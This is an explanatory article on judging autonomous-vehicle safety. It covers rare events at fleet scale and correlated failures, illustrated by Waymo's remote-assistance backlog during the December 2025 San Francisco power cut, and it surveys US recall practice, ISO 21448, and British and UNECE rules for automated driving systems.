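Events that are very rare for a single driver can be routine for a fleet. Waymo said in 2026 that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. The table shows how often different drivers would encounter an event that occurs once in 10 million miles.

| Who is driving | Distance | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 miles a year | Once in 1,000 years |
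| Waymo's fleet | 4 million miles a week | Every two and a half weeks |
| A fleet ten times as large | 40 million miles a week | Four times a week |
| All American traffic | 3 trillion miles a year | About 820 times a day |

The risk per mile is the same in every row. Human drivers as a group would meet this event far more often than Waymo does, and some of them would handle it badly. But each driver would probably be meeting it for the first time, whereas Waymo learns of every case involving its cars. If its cars fail whenever the event occurs, Waymo should expect about three or four more failures during a two-month repair and about seven during a four-month one, so it could hardly call those failures unforeseeable.

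Shared software lets one update repair every car, as Slotkin says, but Koopman and Widen point out that it can also make many cars fail together, which an average per mile doesn't reveal. For example, if each car in a fleet of 3,000 gets stuck once in 3,000 days, independently of the others, the city has to deal with about one stuck car a day. The average would be the same if a shared fault stopped all 3,000 cars at once every eight years.

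San Francisco had a small-scale version of this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across the city, and videos showed several stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software already treated dark signals as four-way stops, and the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm the decision before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The company temporarily suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in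 waves.

In a surge like this,

growth of the backlog = requests arriving per minute − requests answered per minute

If staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 20 minutes to reach staff. These numbers are invented, since Waymo did not publish its own. Waiting cars also obstruct others. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system handles each car in isolation.

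Nearly two years before the event, Koopman and Widen warned that a large power cut affecting traffic signals could make hundreds of automated cars fail at the same time, although Waymo called the event a unique challenge and city officials told residents to stay at home. A crash rate would not have shown this weakness in advance, and it does not include the blocked streets.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts to help them cross more decisively, which should reduce their requests to remote staff for confirmation. If all 7,000 crossings went well, the zero-failure rule puts the failure rate below about one in 2,300 with 95% confidence, which gives some support for the change. However, the crossings took place in one city on one day, and remote staff had confirmed some of them, so they are a poor test of how the cars would perform without confirmation.

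### What the rules require

Under American law, particular failures matter more than the average record. Carmakers can sell a vehicle without prior government approval, but NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Koopman and Widen list the factors in that judgement, including the severity and likelihood of the harm, the usefulness of the product and whether a safer design was feasible. They say that in practice the agency applies the test to one feature or behaviour at a time and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. Tesla had to recall cars it had programmed to roll slowly through stop signs, and a low overall crash rate would not have been a defence.

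In a more recent case, someone petitioned NHTSA in September 2026 to investigate Tesla's Robotaxis, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner provided three links to video footage as evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and records no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so it has not found a defect. But the case shows that the regulator can review a single type of behaviour before anyone is hurt.

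The same approach can miss a car that is bad on average. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like a typical 18-year-old, with quick reactions and poor judgement. Crashes would rise, but there might be no specific fault to recall. A regulator would therefore need to check the overall crash rate as well as use recalls. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, and the proposed topics include safety cases, roadworks and monitoring after deployment. The guidance is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027, according to the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

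The industry standard ISO 21448 covers both known and unknown hazards. Developers who follow it must find and reduce the unknown ones until no unreasonable risk remains. In their paper on safety definitions, Koopman and Widen object that the 2022 edition assumes developers can do this before release. With a heavy tail of rare hazards, many would remain at release. The standard does allow for repairs as new hazards appear, but American regulators have not required carmakers to follow it.

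Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without these cars. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, a car that crashes 30% less often than average still falls short. The full system for authorising cars is due to start in the second half of 2027, under the timetable the government announced in 2025.

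The UN rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A good average would therefore not be enough if one kind of failure still posed an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also have to submit a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety and report serious incidents after launch. The rules rely on these requirements more than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

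Much depends on how each manufacturer interprets the comparison. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be presumed better than the others. One company might simulate an attentive driver in each conflict, while another might compare crash rates. The simulation would be more likely to expose a repeatable failure in a rare situation.

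In June 2026, governments approved two versions of the rules, one for each of two treaties with different members. Regulation 185, the version that lets one country's approval count in others, was not yet in force in early December. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) treaty notice, issued on 30 July, gives members six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, CTV News reported. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to the other treaty, under which each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law.

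Regulators are already discussing what companies should monitor once the rules apply. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 European Commission presentation on warning signs of a crash, tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision with an AUC of 0.83. Measures like these could reveal a dangerous pattern of driving before it injured anyone. But a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is in the road yet may keep a safe distance from everything around it, so a company would have to count that violation separately.
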